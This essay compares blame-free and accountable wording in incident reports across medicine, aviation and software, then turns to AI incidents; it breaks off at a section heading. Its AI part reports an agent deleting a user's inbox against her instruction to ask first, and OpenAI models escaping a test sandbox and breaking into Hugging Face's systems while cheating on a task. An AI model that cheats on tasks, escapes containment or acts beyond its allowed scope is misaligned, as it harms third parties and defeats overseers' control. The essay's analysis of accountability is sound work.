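# Blame-free and accountable language in AI incident reports

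## Incident reports and the choices of wording they involve

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, sent to a body that can learn from it or act on it. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have collected such reports for decades, and governments and companies are now setting up similar systems for artificial intelligence. Many people who run these reporting systems favour blame-free, or non-punitive, language, which describes an event without saying that anyone was at fault. They expect it to bring in more reports and franker ones. Critics prefer accountable language, which says which person or organisation made the decisions that led to the event. They suspect that softer wording hides who failed. Since the summer of 2026, they have made this complaint about AI companies' accounts of what their own systems did, including the intrusion at Hugging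 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What a report contains, and who reads it

Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for reporting incidents. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) sets out a minimal form with fields for the patient's age and sex, the time and place, the type of incident, the outcome, any action taken and the reporter's role. A fuller version adds causes and contributing factors. Both include a free-text field where the reporter describes what happened.

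The part of a report about causes deserves caution because the reporter usually fills in the form before anyone has investigated. WHO warns that such information may be "early, provisional, partial and possibly incorrect". The first explanation of an incident therefore tends to come from someone who saw only part of it.

In hospitals that person is most often a nurse. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), notes that nurses are more likely than physicians to file written reports, and that nurses' mistakes in giving drugs are reported more often than doctors' mistakes in prescribing them or pharmacists' mistakes in dispensing them. The reports are therefore skewed towards nurses, regardless of how they are worded. Patients, manufacturers and organisations also file reports, though usually through separate channels.

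The reader of an incident report may be a manager in the same organization, a regulator that can impose fines, or an outside body with no power over the reporter. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared nine American industries and found that regulators usually oversee the reports that companies must file by law, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run non-punitive systems.

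### Learning and accountability

That division reflects two purposes. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which did much to start the modern patient safety movement, says that a reporting system can hold providers accountable for their performance or supply information that makes care safer. A single system could in principle do both, but the committee thought this would be hard in practice and recommended two kinds of system, run separately. One would be mandatory, cover deaths and serious injuries, and make its findings public. The other would be voluntary and confidential, and would deal mainly with mistakes that did little or no harm.

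Somebody trying to make a hospital ward safer wants the whole sequence of events, including the embarrassing parts. But if reporters expect the report to also be read by somebody who wants to know who did what in order to decide on a penalty, they have a reason to leave those parts out. Wei and Heim give the example of a voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator. If reporters fear fines, they stop reporting and nobody learns anything from the system. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both safety and accountability.

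WHO's *Adverse event reporting*, an earlier set of draft guidelines from 2005, accepts that one system can balance learning and accountability, and that reports made for accountability can also teach if someone has the money to analyse them and share the results. The two purposes also tend to concern different parties. When the Institute of Medicine wrote of accountability, it chiefly meant that of hospitals and other organisations, but the people who are afraid to report are mostly individual staff. An argument for sparing a frightened nurse therefore does not automatically apply to the hospital that employs her, and it applies even less readily to a company writing about its own product.

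### The label

Wording enters a report in three places: the label for the event, the grammar of the sentences and the category on the form.

WHO's 2020 glossary defines "error" as a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan, so the word implies that somebody planned and acted. "Event" means only something that happens to or involves a patient, whether or not anybody did anything. "Defect" places the problem in a product or a design. WHO's 2005 guidelines use a term that combines error and defect, "latent error", for a flaw in design, organisation, training or maintenance that later leads an operator into a mistake.

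*What do family physicians consider an error?* proposes that whether doctors call something an "error" depends partly on whether responsibility seems to lie mainly with an individual or with the system. If that is right, a doctor who writes "error" has often already judged who or what was responsible, and a count of "errors" partly reflects those judgements.

Even "near miss" has competing definitions. In this report it means an event that could have caused harm but did not. WHO's 2020 guidance limits the term to incidents that never reached the patient, so a transfusion of the wrong unit of blood that happened to be compatible counts as a "no harm incident". The 2005 guidelines include events where only luck prevented harm, so the same transfusion could be a near miss. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, also uses the narrower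 definition. If a nurse hands a patient the wrong pill and the patient notices and refuses it, that is already an incident. Two hospitals with identical records could therefore publish quite different numbers of near misses if they used different definitions.

When a label triggers a legal duty, the writer also has an interest in whether it is applied. Wei and Heim describe how, when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that any defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

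### The grammar

Agentive wording names who did the act ("the nurse gave the wrong dose"), while agentless wording leaves the actor out ("the wrong dose was given"). In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) contrast "John dropped the vase", the usual English way of describing an accident, with "The vase broke itself", which is closer to the Spanish or Japanese way. They think the English habit draws attention to human error.

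An invented case shows how much turns on this. A patient is on a morphine drip that should run at 5 millilitres an hour. The night nurse, who has fourteen patients, keys in 50. In March the hospital had switched off the pumps' high-dose alarm because it sounded too often. A colleague notices the patient's shallow breathing, and after treatment the patient recovers. Here are three reports, all true:

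1. "The nurse set the pump to 50 instead of 5 and gave the patient ten times the prescribed dose."
2. "The pump was set to 50 instead of 5 and the patient was given ten times the prescribed dose."
3. "The hospital switched off the pumps' high-dose alarm in March. On a shift with one nurse for fourteen patients, the nurse set a pump to 50 instead of 5. No alarm sounded, and the patient received ten times the prescribed dose."

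The first report doesn't call the nurse careless, but it gives her act as the only cause, so a reader looking for a remedy will probably think of retraining or discipline. The second gives the same cause without mentioning her. This avoids accusing anyone, but it also leaves outsiders with nobody to question. Her colleagues, who know the rota, will still work out who it was, so the wording protects her less than it seems to. The third still includes the nurse's slip, but it first lists two earlier conditions, one of them a decision attributed to the hospital, so a reader will ask about the alarm.

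The first report is agentive but hardly accountable in the sense used here, since it names the last person to touch the pump and leaves out the decision that made her slip dangerous. Accountable and blame-free language often conflict, but they are not opposites. The third report is both, because it records who decided what without judging anyone.

The third report also contains more facts than the others, so the differences aren't only grammatical. Comparing the first report with the second tests the effect of naming the nurse. The first and third both name her, but the third adds facts. The second and third differ in both ways.

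### The category, and who picks it

Free text is hard to count, so most systems also record a category, and the statistics are based on those categories. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) describes a case similar to the morphine pump. A doctor enters a drug order, the ordering software lets the same order go in twice, and someone catches the duplicate before it does harm. Depending on the scheme, a coder could classify this as a medication error, a slip by the person at the keyboard, a problem with how the ward organises its work, or a fault in the software's design. Each category suggests a different party responsible for the problem and a different fix. Jabin argues that "use error" tends to become the default because the user's action is easier to observe than the way the design encouraged it. The paper is a viewpoint article and doesn't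 count how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and can occur without anyone intending to assign blame.

Who classifies an incident matters as much as the categories available. In the national system for England and Wales, reporters record the severity of harm as they perceive it, according to *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*. *Learning without Borders* reports that at the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical director made the final decision on whether a reported case met the definition of a medical error.

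In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) measured how much the recorded severity of an event can depend on who describes it. In five years of records from a large London hospital, they found 446 events that staff had reported and patients had also complained about. In 78 of these, the complaint described major harm or death, but staff had recorded 69.2% of the 78 as a near miss, no harm or low harm. Whenever staff put an event in the most severe categories, patients did too, so the disagreement ran one way. Some of it has an innocent explanation, since staff write soon after the event and patients write later, when they know how things turned out. The sample also includes only events that drew complaints, where disagreement is more likely than usual. Even so, a hospital that investigated only the events its staff marked as severe would have passed over most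 of the 78.

### Who can be named

In the pump case, a report could name the nurse, her employer or the pump's manufacturer. The choice helps decide who hears about the event. Under the American rules that the Institute of Medicine described in 2000, manufacturers had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration, and hospitals had to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. If a report mentions only the nurse, no one has a reason to notify the manufacturer or the agency.

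AI adds another candidate, the model itself. It usually has a developer, which builds the AI system, and a deployer, which puts it to use, though these may be the same company. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task (the term is related to "agentive" only by its Latin root). Because an agent acts, it easily becomes the subject of the sentence, as the nurse did. Wei and Heim's list of harms from AI systems includes, for example, that such systems "accidentally deleted all of a company's code". This wording makes the AI system the actor and mentions neither the developer nor whoever gave the software permission to delete things.

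Naming a nurse in a report at least identifies someone who can explain her actions and whom an employer or a court can hold accountable. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but nobody can fine it. Agentive wording about an AI agent can therefore look like accountable language without naming anyone who could answer for the event.

The terms "sandbox" and "misalignment" raise the same problem. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a system under test away from real networks. "The agent escaped the sandbox" and "the developer left the sandbox connected to the internet" may describe the same incident. Misalignment is behaviour of an AI system that departs from what its developers or users intended. Rather like "error", the term places the problem in the model's behaviour and leaves open who trained the model, tested it and let it run.

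### Four meanings of "non-punitive"

So far the subject has been words. But "non-punitive" also describes rules, and people use it for at least four different things.

"Blame-free" can mean neutral wording, as in the second pump report. It can also mean a rule against punishment, such as a hospital's promise not to discipline staff for mistakes they report. The best-known such policy is just culture, under which organisations punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. The term can also mean confidentiality, where the recipient doesn't reveal the reporter's identity, or legal immunity, such as a safe harbour, which is a legal promise to spare people some penalties if they report an incident promptly and honestly. A weaker legal protection covers the document rather than the person. WHO notes that in some jurisdictions incident data and investigation reports are immune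 from disclosure to courts.

Any of the four can exist without the others. The night nurse could file a neutral report and lose her job over it. Her hospital could promise not to discipline her, and the patient's lawyers could still obtain the report. A confidential report could describe an unnamed colleague as reckless. Software teams write blameless postmortems, which review a failure by looking for causes in the system rather than a culprit. These usually combine neutral wording with an understanding that nobody on the team will suffer for being candid, but they don't bind regulators.

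Even careful sources shift from one meaning to another. WHO's 2005 guidelines list "non-punitive", "confidential" and "independent" as separate marks of a successful system. They define "non-punitive" as freedom from retaliation or punishment as a result of reporting, which does not cover wording. A page earlier, though, they recommend confidentiality as the best way to protect reporters from blame.

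Much of the evidence comes from reforms that changed wording and other things at the same time. One example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme that reformers most often hold up as a model. Wei and Heim write that NASA receives the reports instead of the aviation regulator, that identifying details are removed, and that the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The scheme's long record of collecting reports is therefore little evidence of what neutral wording would achieve without those protections.

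Experiments can have the same weakness. Heraghty and colleagues gave 93 construction staff one of three accounts of the same real accident and asked each for three recommendations. Among readers of the conventional account, which concentrated on human error, about 28% of recommendations were aimed at the people involved, compared with 8% for an account built around the organisation's systems and about 5% for one that set out each participant's own story. Only readers of the conventional account proposed punishing anyone, which they did four times. But the second and third accounts also contained facts that the first left out, as the third pump report does. The experiment therefore shows that the way an investigator writes up an accident changes what readers recommend, but not how much of that change comes from the wording.

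## The case for blame-free language

The people who made the case for blame-free reporting were mostly writing about punishment and the causes of accidents. Wording was one part of a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Most failures have causes in the surrounding system, such as equipment, staffing and management decisions.
2. The people who know most about those causes are often the ones who would take the blame.
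3. People who fear punishment stay silent, or leave out the parts that matter.
4. Blaming words suggest that punishment is coming, and they make it easy for an investigator to stop at a person.

Only the last step is about language, so someone could accept the other three, ban punishment for honest mistakes, and still let reporters write however they like.

### Causes behind the person

The best-known version of the systems argument comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted a "person approach", which attributes accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness, with a "system approach", in which investigators expect people to err even in the best organisations and ask why the defences failed.

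Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, human checks and procedures all have holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, which Reason traced to decisions by designers, builders, writers of procedures and top management. In the invented morphine case, keying in 50 was an active failure and the silenced alarm was a latent condition. A hospital can find out that its alarms are off before anyone gets hurt, even though nobody can predict the next slip.

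The Institute of Medicine analysed a similar case from an operating theatre. A nurse a few weeks into the job set up three infusion pumps, one of which was slightly different from the models she knew. The anaesthesiologist arrived late from another operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one pump let a drug flow freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. When the hospital reviewed the case two weeks later, the anaesthesiologist was convinced that the tubing had been inserted incorrectly, and the nurse felt that he had not checked the pumps properly. Neither knew whether a pump could have a mechanism to prevent free flow, though that was probably the most useful thing to find out. The committee thought a typical hospital would have retrained the nurse, which would not have changed the equipment, the scheduling or the way new staff learned the job.

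The case for blame-free language accepts that people make mistakes. The committee cites an estimate that human error plays a part in 60–80% of accidents, and adds that attributing an accident to human error is different from assigning blame. It is harder to establish how often the person is blameless. Reason reports that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless, but someone who already takes the systems view will probably reach that judgement more readily.

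Anaesthesia offers better evidence that changing the system works. In *Error in Medicine* (1994), Lucian Leape, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, credited anaesthesiologists with leading medicine in designing fail-safe systems. He put deaths from anaesthesia at one in 10,000 to 20,000 about a decade earlier and at fewer than one in 200,000 when he wrote. The drop in deaths is a good reason to look for causes in the system, but it has little bearing on how to word a report.

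### Fear and silence

Leape wanted health workers to think differently about errors and their causes, and part of his article explains why doctors hid their mistakes. He argues that medical training taught them to expect perfection of themselves and to see an error as a failure of character. He reports a common reaction among physicians: "How can there be an error without negligence?" A doctor who thinks this way and also fears colleagues, patients and lawsuits has strong reasons to conceal a mistake or shift the blame. In one study Leape cites, only half of junior hospital doctors had discussed their most significant mistake with a senior physician.

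Hospitals relied on training and punishment to prevent errors. Leape objected that everyone errs often, so a system that depends on faultless work is bound to fail. He cited an intensive care unit where each patient received an average of 178 "activities" a day and staff made 1.7 errors. Staff did about 99% of the work correctly, but Leape noted that their failure rate was still higher than the aviation or nuclear power industries would tolerate. Punishment seems unlikely to achieve much at that rate, since a hospital that punished every error would punish someone nearly twice a day for each patient.

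Fear also affected the content of the reports that hospitals did receive. According to Leape, staff often saw incident reports as instruments of punishment and didn't file them, and the reports they did file almost always focused on an individual's misconduct. A hospital could therefore collect plenty of reports and still learn very little about its equipment or staffing. In *Reducing errors in medicine*, Berwick and Leape (1999) described the usual reaction to a medical error as an attempt to assign blame and punish someone, and wrote that this "will not work". Leape later told Managed Care, a trade magazine, that reporting rises dramatically when a punitive system changes, a claim that can be checked against hospital records.

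Reason also argued that an organisation can't find its recurring traps without detailed reports, and that people won't write those unless they trust whoever receives them. He thought the Soviet Union's lack of such a reporting culture had contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

He also wrote that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, and that separating a worker's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility is clearly in managers' interests. The original case against blame was therefore partly a complaint about management. The aim was for investigators to spend less time on the nurse so that they would reach the people who had bought the pumps and drawn up the rota.

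### What the wording adds

The founders of this position were less careful about language than their followers. Reason writes that the Chernobyl operators "wrongly violated plant procedures" and switched off one safety system after another, so he both names who acted and judges them. He objects to investigators who stop at the operators' actions, because almost every such act has a history that leads back through the organisation.

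Hindsight bias is a better reason to care about wording. According to the Institute of Medicine, people who know how an event ended see warnings that nobody noticed at the time, and tend to pick out one cause and overlook the others. Phrases such as "failed to notice" and "should have checked" build that bias into the report.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who co-authored the construction-staff experiment, comes closest to turning this into a rule for writers. In *What about People's Own Responsibility?*, a chapter of his field guide to human error, he warns that the first story people tell about an accident is full of counterfactuals and offers judgements in place of explanations. "The nurse should have checked the rate" describes something that did not happen and leaves little more to say. "The nurse relied on the alarm, which had caught wrong rates before" still names her, but a reader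 will want to know what happened to the alarm.

Requiring writers to explain why an action made sense at the time is a narrower and more useful rule than asking for neutral language in general. "The pump was set to 50" is neutral, but it explains the choice of setting no better than an accusation would.

### Aviation: an investigation that does not assign blame

International aviation law separates learning from blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating accidents in *Annex 13* to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The 2010 edition makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO first adopted a provision on the objective of investigations in December 1975. When it announced its latest changes to the annex in March 2026, it again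 described prevention as the only purpose.

The annex defines loaded words such as "cause". A cause can be something a person did or failed to do, but under the definition, identifying it does not imply fault or legal liability. An investigator can therefore write that the captain descended too early and list this as a cause. This keeps reports specific, though a newspaper reader who has never seen the definition may well take "cause" to mean "fault".

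Blame-free reporting in aviation protects individuals while identifying companies. The investigating authority must not disclose the names of the people involved, and in 2010 ICAO removed the pilot's name from the first notification that countries send one another. That notification must still include the aircraft's manufacturer, owner and operator, where known.

The ICAO annex still allows proceedings to apportion blame or liability, but requires them to be separate from the safety investigation. Investigators' interviews and cockpit recordings stay out of those proceedings unless the country's justice authorities decide that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. ICAO explains that if such material is used in disciplinary, civil or criminal cases, people may stop speaking openly to investigators.

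The clause also depends on who writes the report. In aviation, an independent state authority investigates and publishes its findings. The airline can propose advisers who take part and can comment on a draft, but it does not control the inquiry. Some authorities, however, have ended an investigation early or handed it to another body. The March 2026 amendment, which will apply from November 2028, responds to those cases. Where there is a conflict of interest, ICAO suggests that a country delegate the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. When an AI company uses aviation's no-blame language in a report on its own system, the report has no independent author.

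### Software and the blameless postmortem

Software engineers adapted these ideas for reviewing outages. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, described the practice in his 2012 essay *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Etsy engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident gave a detailed account of what they did and when, what they saw, expected and assumed, and how they understood the sequence of events. In return, the company promised not to punish them.

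Blame-free writing, unlike agentless writing, includes who did what. An engineer explains which command she ran and why she thought it was safe. She faces no penalty, and the explanation doesn't end at "human error".

Allspaw describes a cycle that starts when managers punish an engineer for an incident. Other engineers stop trusting the managers and keep quiet about details, the managers lose touch with how the work gets done, and hidden weaknesses stay in place until the next incident. He gives no figures, and his evidence is mainly his experience at Etsy and with engineers he knew. Google's engineers recommend a similar blame-free practice in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which helped make it standard in the industry. The practice's popularity shows that engineers find it workable, but not how many outages it prevents.

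When the practice began at Etsy, the company that could have punished people promised not to, and it was also the main reader of the reviews. Once a company publishes a postmortem, its readers include customers and regulators, who have made no such promise.

### Just culture as the limit

All the main advocates accepted, to some extent, the objection that a rule against blame protects people who deserve it. Leape wanted ways to identify and correct "egregious behaviors". The Institute of Medicine wrote that people must still be vigilant and "held responsible for their actions", and acknowledged that punishment might suit deliberate wrongdoing. Reason said that trust requires a just culture, in which everybody understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts.

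The usual way to draw that line uses three categories, which David Marx, a safety specialist whose work Reason cites, did much to popularise. Honest error is an unintended slip or mistake, and the organisation should console the person and fix whatever made the error likely. At-risk behaviour is a risky habit whose danger the person either no longer sees or believes is justified, and it calls for coaching. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, and it may deserve punishment.

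The night nurse who typed 50 instead of 5 made an honest error. If she had skipped the ward's required second-nurse check of the pump because everyone skipped it on busy nights, that would be a risky habit. If she had known the rate was dangerous and left the pump running to finish her shift on time, most people would call it reckless. The patient receives the same overdose in all three versions. The categories depend on what the nurse knew and chose, so nobody can apply them using a report that leaves her out or records only the outcome.

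A common check is the substitution test, which Reason included in a 1997 book on organisational accidents. The test is whether a colleague with similar training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little, because the next person will probably do it too.

The test is weaker when bad practice is widespread. In its discussion of the *Challenger* disaster, the Institute of Medicine describes the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept small departures from the rules and then larger ones. If every nurse on the ward skips the second check, every one of them passes the test. That is the right result for the nurses, but somebody still has to ask who ran a ward where the check had become impossible. The test was designed for individuals and works poorly for the managers above them.

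Asked whether a blameless process lets everyone "off the hook", Allspaw answers no, then "Well, maybe", because it depends on what the phrase means. Engineers escape punishment, but they have to explain what happened and help prevent a repeat. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". This obligation is probably more useful than a reprimand, but an injured patient, or a customer who has lost data, may also want to know who will answer for what has already happened.

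### Who draws the line?

In his book on just culture, Dekker argues that who has the authority to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where the line is. "Reckless" is a judgement somebody makes after the event, usually knowing how badly things turned out.

Allspaw argues that the people doing the work must help draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, because managers can't work out on their own where it falls. Engineers know which shortcuts are normal and which would shock their colleagues, but they may be lenient towards habits they share, and the people harmed have no say. Leaving the decision to managers creates the conflict of interest that Reason described. In the morphine case, the hospital's managers would be choosing between two explanations, the nurse's recklessness and their own decision about the alarm. In aviation, safety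 investigators explain the accident, and courts or regulators judge the people involved. That seems the soundest of these arrangements, but it needs an outside investigator and an outside judge, and many organisations have neither.

### The argument for protecting AI disclosures

For AI companies, the argument starts from incentives. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents. They also explained why developers tend not to, in a passage quoted in Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues' collection of proposals on AI incident reporting. The company that discloses an incident suffers the harms, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) called this "a classic collective action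 problem", made worse when companies can't trust their competitors to disclose too.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five companies each have one incident. Publishing an account of it costs a company $10 million in lost business and saves each of the other four $4 million by helping them avoid the same failure. If all five publish, each loses $10 million, saves $16 million thanks to the other four accounts, and ends up $6 million ahead. But whatever the others do, each company saves itself $10 million by not publishing. If they all reason this way, nobody publishes and each company is $6 million worse off than if all five had.

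General agreement that reporting is good doesn't solve this, because someone can sincerely support reporting and still prefer that a competitor report first. In a 2023 survey that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that labs working towards artificial general intelligence should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs.

Avin and colleagues suggest letting companies disclose anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require reporting. Anonymity would reduce the cost, but in the example above silence would still be cheaper even if publishing cost only $1 million. Companies therefore need a further reward for sharing voluntarily, such as access to other companies' reports only if they contribute their own. Real companies have some reasons to disclose, including credit for candour and the risk that someone else will reveal the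 incident first, so the example overstates the problem, though it still describes the basic incentive fairly.

A candid report can also hurt an AI company in court. If its engineers write that they had noticed a weakness weeks before their system exploited it, a plaintiff could cite the report to show that the company knew of the risk. The Institute of Medicine saw the same problem in hospitals and asked Congress to protect data collected for safety purposes, because fear of legal discovery discouraged people from looking for errors. Shrishak (2023), one of the AI proposals that Stein-Perlman and colleagues collected, recommends that near-miss reports be voluntary, confidential and easy to file, that reporters receive limited immunity from fines, and that a trusted third party rather than a regulator keep the database. Immunity from fines would not stop private lawsuits, so a company's lawyers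 might still advise against writing too candidly.

Changing the words does little to protect a company from bad publicity or lawsuits. If it writes "an access control was misconfigured" instead of "we misconfigured the access control", a court can still ask who configured it. The collective-action argument supports confidentiality and perhaps some legal immunity. But even medicine's reformers at the Institute of Medicine did not want to shield information about the most serious harms from public disclosure when those harms turned out to result from errors.

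The original argument applies most naturally to an AI company's staff. An engineer who accidentally leaves a sandbox connected to the internet is much like the night nurse, and colleagues will learn more from her if she isn't afraid. The executives who set her deadline and decided how many people would check her work are in the hospital's position, and Reason wanted investigators to trace accidents back to decisions like those.

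## The case for naming who is responsible

Critics of blame-free language make two complaints, which call for different remedies. One is that euphemisms such as "unexpected outcome" can make a failure sound like bad luck. The other is that sentences such as "The AI went rogue" name the model and leave out the company that built or ran it.

Harsh language can protect a company from blame, just as gentle language can. Calling a model "rogue" suggests that it deliberately disobeyed, and a hospital would hardly use the word for a nurse who mistyped a number. It also implies that someone had set rules for the model to disobey, which makes a developer that set few rules look more careful than it was. "We left the test environment connected to the internet" sounds much milder, but a regulator can tell from it whom to question.

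### Harmed patients and soft words

Complaints about euphemism have a longer history in medicine. For *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2003), Thomas Gallagher and colleagues held focus groups with 52 patients and 46 physicians. The patients wanted to hear what had happened, why, and how the hospital would stop it from happening again. The physicians agreed that patients should hear about harmful errors, but they chose their words carefully and often described the harm without mentioning an error. In the morphine case, a doctor might tell the family that the patient "became very drowsy and needed treatment". This is true but gives the family no reason to ask about the pump. The groups were small and relied on what people said they did, so they are better evidence that the habit exists than of how common it is.

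Another dispute concerns the phrase "second victim", which Albert Wu, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, used in 2000 to describe a doctor who is distressed by their own mistake and gets little help from colleagues. The patient is the first victim. In *Abandon the term "second victim"* (2019), Melissa Clarkson, Helen Haskell and two other advocates for harmed patients objected that victims bear no responsibility for what happens to them. They thought the phrase encouraged hospitals and their staff to see harm to patients as bad luck that nobody could have prevented. Wu and other defenders of the phrase replied that it is memorable and conveys how urgently such staff need help.

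This argument was about words rather than punishment. Words that comfort a nurse may sound like a denial to a bereaved family, and a hospital would lose little by giving up the phrase, since it can offer the same counselling under another name.

In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two physicians prominent in the patient safety movement, objected to the rule against punishment. They accepted that most errors come from faulty systems, but pointed out that many doctors and nurses still failed to clean their hands after years of effort to make it easy. They argued that once a hospital has taught its staff a safety rule, removed the obstacles to following it and checked compliance fairly, it should penalise people who persistently ignore it, for instance by briefly suspending a doctor's right to treat patients.

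On this view the hospital has to do its own part first, so the managers who silenced the pump alarm couldn't start by punishing the nurse. The policy also needs records that identify people, because reports that leave out who acted can't show whether one doctor skipped hand washing forty times or forty doctors skipped it once each.

In *No Blame No Gain?* (2020), Joshua Parker and Ben Davies argue that defenders of a no-blame culture fail to distinguish blaming people from holding them responsible. A colleague could tell the night nurse that the wrong rate was her mistake and expect her to help put things right, without anger or contempt. Parker and Davies would hold staff responsible only for errors they could have foreseen and avoided. They add that many clinicians already feel responsible after such an error, and that this feeling is legitimate. The distinction seems sound, but a nurse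 whose employer keeps the report on file may struggle to tell being held responsible from being blamed.

### Making the model the actor

An AI company can blame its model for an incident, though it can't plead distress as a nurse can. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls it "accountability laundering" when companies say that the algorithm did it. Ahmed reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) that she used the term at a conference in Barcelona in March 2026, four months before the news about Hugging Face. People at the conference were discussing Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. Yue had told the AI agent OpenClaw to check with her before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway. She had tested the agent on a small mailbox and then given it her full one, which she called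 a "rookie mistake".

Yue did not deflect responsibility, but her admission is incomplete in the same way as the first pump report, because it doesn't explain why an instruction to ask first stopped working on a large mailbox. Crawford wants an audit of the whole process. Fortune (2026) reported that she also speaks of "accountability forensics", meaning systems that trace where decisions are made. Without them, she says, responsibility could lie with the designer, the deployer, the business customer or the user, and everyone can say they don't know yet.

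Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, made a related complaint about OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026. The company had announced that two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a task. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Klonick argued that OpenAI had presented its own control failure as a sign of how capable its models were: "The apology doubles as an advertisement." She thought the remedy also looked like a sale, because OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that offers the same models for defensive use.

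Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged the intrusion. Her explanation is "criti-hype", a term she credits to the technology historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so also works as marketing. Anyone who warns that OpenAI's models can break out of confinement is also telling investors that the models are powerful, and she notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

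Klonick would have started with the company's decisions. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and, in her view, misconfigured the containment. She cites the security specialist Jake Williams, who observed that "the model escaped the sandbox" can also be an admission that someone built the sandbox wrong.

Klonick thinks the story people choose to tell about the incident also affects legislation. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful. She would prefer independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to third parties.

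Her contrast is slightly overstated, because by her own account the bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is one of her remedies. She concludes that someone "left the door open", but she also says the models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Her phrase doesn't fit a flaw nobody knew about, even if relying on that software was a design decision. Her main point doesn't depend on this, however. Readers who hear only about the models' ingenuity have little reason to ask who lowered the safeguards.

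Other critics worry more about control and accuracy than about marketing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *'Going rogue'* that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks phrases like "going rogue" make AI harder to control. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate the threat. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes a narrower point about OpenAI agents that got into government databases. He says the agents did things that OpenAI hadn't predicted but doesn't appear to have forbidden. If so, "rogue" is inaccurate, because the agents broke no rule. But Higgins infers this from a short post by OpenAI's chief executive, which is weak evidence of what the agents' instructions contained.

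### The Associated Press and its advice to journalists

The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has advice about both complaints. Its advice on euphemism is in an expanded entry on "accident" and "crash", announced in September 2025, which warns against implying that nobody was to blame when negligence is possible (AP Stylebook, 2025).

AP's guidance on AI addresses who is acting. An early version, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems and to remember that people with their own aims build them. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that AP added an entry on "AI agent" in May 2026. The entry describes such systems as acting autonomously, though it also says they act on behalf of a person or institution.

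In September 2026, the AP reminded journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It asked them instead to describe what a system does and how well it works, and to say who made it and whom it might affect. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the reminder annoyed many AI enthusiasts.

Anika Collier Navaroli defended the advice in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October column in Columbia Journalism Review. She tells of a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She writes that nobody would say this child had gone wild or escaped containment, because the child was good at recognising patterns and had plenty of motivation. Two years earlier, Navaroli had argued that when AI companies make their products seem human, they remove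 accountability for flaws that people designed into them.

Her comparison supports AP only in part. "Motivation" is a word for wanting something, which AP says AI systems don't do. The hotel would also need to know both that its passwords are easy to guess and that children will guess them.

AP's advice to report who built a system probably does more for accountability than its objection to words that describe systems as having mental states. A reporter who writes "the agent wanted to pass the test, and OpenAI had lowered its safeguards" breaks the rule against saying a system wants something, but tells readers what the company did. A reporter who writes "The system generated unauthorised network traffic" follows that rule but doesn't mention the company.

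### The FTC chairman's hammer

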